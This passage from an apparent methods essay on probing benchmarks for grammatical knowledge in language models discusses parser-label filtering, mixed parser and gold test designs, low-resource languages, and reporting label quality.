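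Constructed sentences are now widely used to study grammaticality. BLiMP, the best-known collection, contains pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". Graichen and colleagues found that only 42 of the 337 articles in their review used a benchmark, and 29 of those used BLiMP. They caution that BLiMP covers only phenomena that fit into such pairs. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses BLiMP's 67 datasets and another 134 from a newer collection, SCaMP, each with 2,000 items. With so many phenomena, researchers can train a probe on one and test it on another, which makes it harder for the probe to succeed by learning the quirks of a single template.

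*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) tests its probe on sentences that differ in plausibility, as well as on BLiMP and other grammaticality benchmarks. A probe that responds mostly to grammar should do badly on the plausibility test. If it does well, it has probably learned to recognise likely sentences instead.

### Keeping only the sentences on which parsers agree

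Running two or more parsers and discarding the sentences on which they disagree takes little effort and preserves natural text. Weiss and colleagues got better training data this way, but the method does not remove errors that the parsers share.

Keeping only the sentences on which two parsers agree improves the labels less when the parsers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each parser labels 85% of sentences correctly in a two-class task. If their errors are independent, they agree on 74.5% of the sentences, and about 97% of the agreed labels are correct. If half of each parser's errors are on sentences that the other also gets wrong, they agree on 85%, but only about 91% of the agreed labels are correct.

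The remaining wrong labels are likely to be on sentences that many systems, including the probe, get wrong. Filtering therefore reduces the number of wrong labels but may raise the copying rate among the rest. A builder can lower this risk by choosing parsers with different designs and, if possible, different training data.

*ProofVerifier* (2026) used a much stricter filter on labels for mathematical proofs, and people still disagreed with some of the labels that passed. Language models judged each proof five times, and the researchers kept only proofs on which all five judgments agreed. They then compared samples from each part of the data with human judgments, requiring agreement of 75% in the first round, 80% in the second and 90% in the third. In the parts they accepted, the unanimous labels matched the human ones 94.3% of the time on average. Some of the remaining disagreements may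 be human mistakes.

Checking each part separately would also suit parser labels. A builder could group sentences by construction or class, check a sample from each group, and discard or relabel the groups that fail. Otherwise, an overall label accuracy of 95% might hide a rare class in which half the labels are wrong.

Filtering also favours short sentences, as Weiss and colleagues' data showed. A builder can select sentences to match the original range of lengths, but the long ones that survive filtering will still be unusually easy to parse. The benchmark might therefore never reveal an encoder's weakness on difficult syntax.

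Comparing the labels instead of the whole trees would keep more sentences. Two parsers may disagree about a prepositional phrase but agree that the main verb is in the past tense, and the disagreement doesn't matter for the Tense task. But agreement on a label is weaker evidence than agreement on a tree, especially in a task with two classes, where two parsers can reach the same wrong label through different mistakes.

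### Training on parser labels and scoring on gold ones

A mixed benchmark uses parser labels for the large training set and gold labels for the test set. If the probe copies a parser error, this lowers its score, as it did in the tree comparison by Shi and colleagues.

The test set doesn't need to be very large. With 2,000 gold sentences, a score near 85% has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. If annotators draw a full tree for each sentence, those trees can supply labels for all five parser-labelled tasks of the 2018 suite. The sentences should come from the same kind of text as the training set, or a low score might only reflect a change of genre.

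But the probe still learns from wrong labels, and that can distort a comparison of encoders in a new way. In this invented example, 85% of the parser's labels are correct in a two-class task:

| Labels for training and testing | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Parser, parser | 92.8% | 82.7% |
| Parser, gold | 83.8% | 88.7% |
| Gold, gold | 95.0% | 92.0% |

Encoder A's vectors contain slightly better information about tense, as the last row shows. They also make the parser's errors easier to predict, so a probe trained on parser labels copies 80% of those errors, compared with 30% for Encoder B. The copied errors are marked wrong on the gold test set, so Encoder A scores lower than Encoder B. The scores in the middle row are the probes' true accuracies, but they are a poor guide to what the encoders contain.

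Two additions would make the mixed design more reliable. The first is to keep only agreed labels in the training set. Losing difficult sentences does less harm there than in the test set, which still contains the full range. The second is to train two more probes, one on a small set of gold labels and one on a parser-labelled set of the same size. If the probe trained on gold labels scores substantially higher, the parser labels were lowering the probe's score.

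A treebank is probably the best starting point for a new English benchmark about sentence structure if about 10,000 sentences are enough. Generated sentences are a good supplement when the question is about one specific structure. The mixed design makes more sense when the probe needs far more data than people can label. Filtered parser labels are the weakest choice for a test set, because filtering keeps the shared errors and drops the hard sentences.

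### Languages with weak parsers

Parser labels are a worse option in many other languages. *Empirical Analysis for Unsupervised Universal Dependency Parse Tree Aggregation* (2024) compares many parsers and combines their trees into one, without knowing in advance which parser is best. On a large Czech treebank, the parsers' average score was 87.0 and the best combination scored 91.4. The average and best combination were 43.1 and 70.2 on Breton, and 36.1 and 51.4 on Buryat. Combining the trees keeps every sentence, unlike filtering, and it helped most where the parsers were weak. But trees with scores of 50 or 70 are still a poor basis for labels. The choice of method also matters, since another way of combining the Breton trees scored only 47.7, below the 65.6 of the best single parser.

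Eger and colleagues therefore took grammatical labels for Turkish and Russian from Universal Dependencies, and those for Georgian from the Georgian National Corpus, instead of using parsers. This limited what they could test. Their Turkish task on the distance between subject and verb had only 1,642 sentences, and in the task on subject number, one class was five times as large as the other. The Georgian corpus had no dependency annotation, so they left out both tasks for that language.

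For subject–verb agreement, they used natural sentences but created the labels themselves. They listed common verbs with their present-tense forms, found Wikipedia sentences containing these verbs, and changed the verb to another of its forms in half of the sentences. The method needs no parser and produced 10,000 sentences in each language. Some labels may still be wrong, because Turkish and Georgian often omit the subject, and a sentence without one can be correct with several forms of the verb.

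Correlations between the encoders' results in English and their results in the other three languages were mostly close to zero or weakly positive. The smaller and less balanced datasets may partly explain this. Still, a ranking or a good set-up for English may not carry over to other languages.

Aravapalli, Marreddy and colleagues (2024), in *IndicSentEval*, likewise used existing annotated corpora to build a benchmark of about 47,000 sentences, which covers eight properties in Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam. They had no constituency trees for these languages, so they measured the depth of dependency trees and sorted the depths into five ranges, such as 3 to 5 and 6 to 8. Ranges make labels less sensitive to small mistakes. An error that adds one level to a tree changes the label only when the correct depth is at the top of its range, which is one depth in three for these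 two ranges. However, the benchmark can't distinguish an encoder that captures exact depth from one that captures it roughly.

### What to publish with the benchmark

A benchmark's data files should include information about label quality, as should its paper, because labels can remain in use long after most people have forgotten how they were made. For example, *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) uses FlashHolmes, a collection of nearly 200 probing datasets whose syntax group includes tasks from the 2018 suite. Someone who downloads such a collection may never read the original paper's warning about Seq2Tree.

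Averages can hide the problem too. Graichen and colleagues found that only 11 of 25 papers with BLiMP results reported them by category, and they ask researchers to publish complete results. For a benchmark with parser labels, complete results would include the following:

- **The parser and its version.** Give the name of the pre-trained model, the treebank it learned from and the script that turns a parse into a label. A general description isn't enough, as the mismatched labels of Ravichander and colleagues showed.
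- **Label accuracy for each task, with its confidence interval.** State how many sentences people checked, whether they saw the parser's answer first and how many sentences they couldn't decide. If the benchmark has rare classes, check enough sentences to report them separately.
- **Scores on a gold subset, next to the scores on parser labels.** Publish the subset with both labels for every sentence. Anyone who later tests a new encoder can then count its copied errors without annotating anything.
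- **Every encoder trained on that parser's output.** Mark these encoders in the results table and leave them out when naming the best score. The same applies to an encoder that needs a parse as input, or one trained on the output of a closely related parser.
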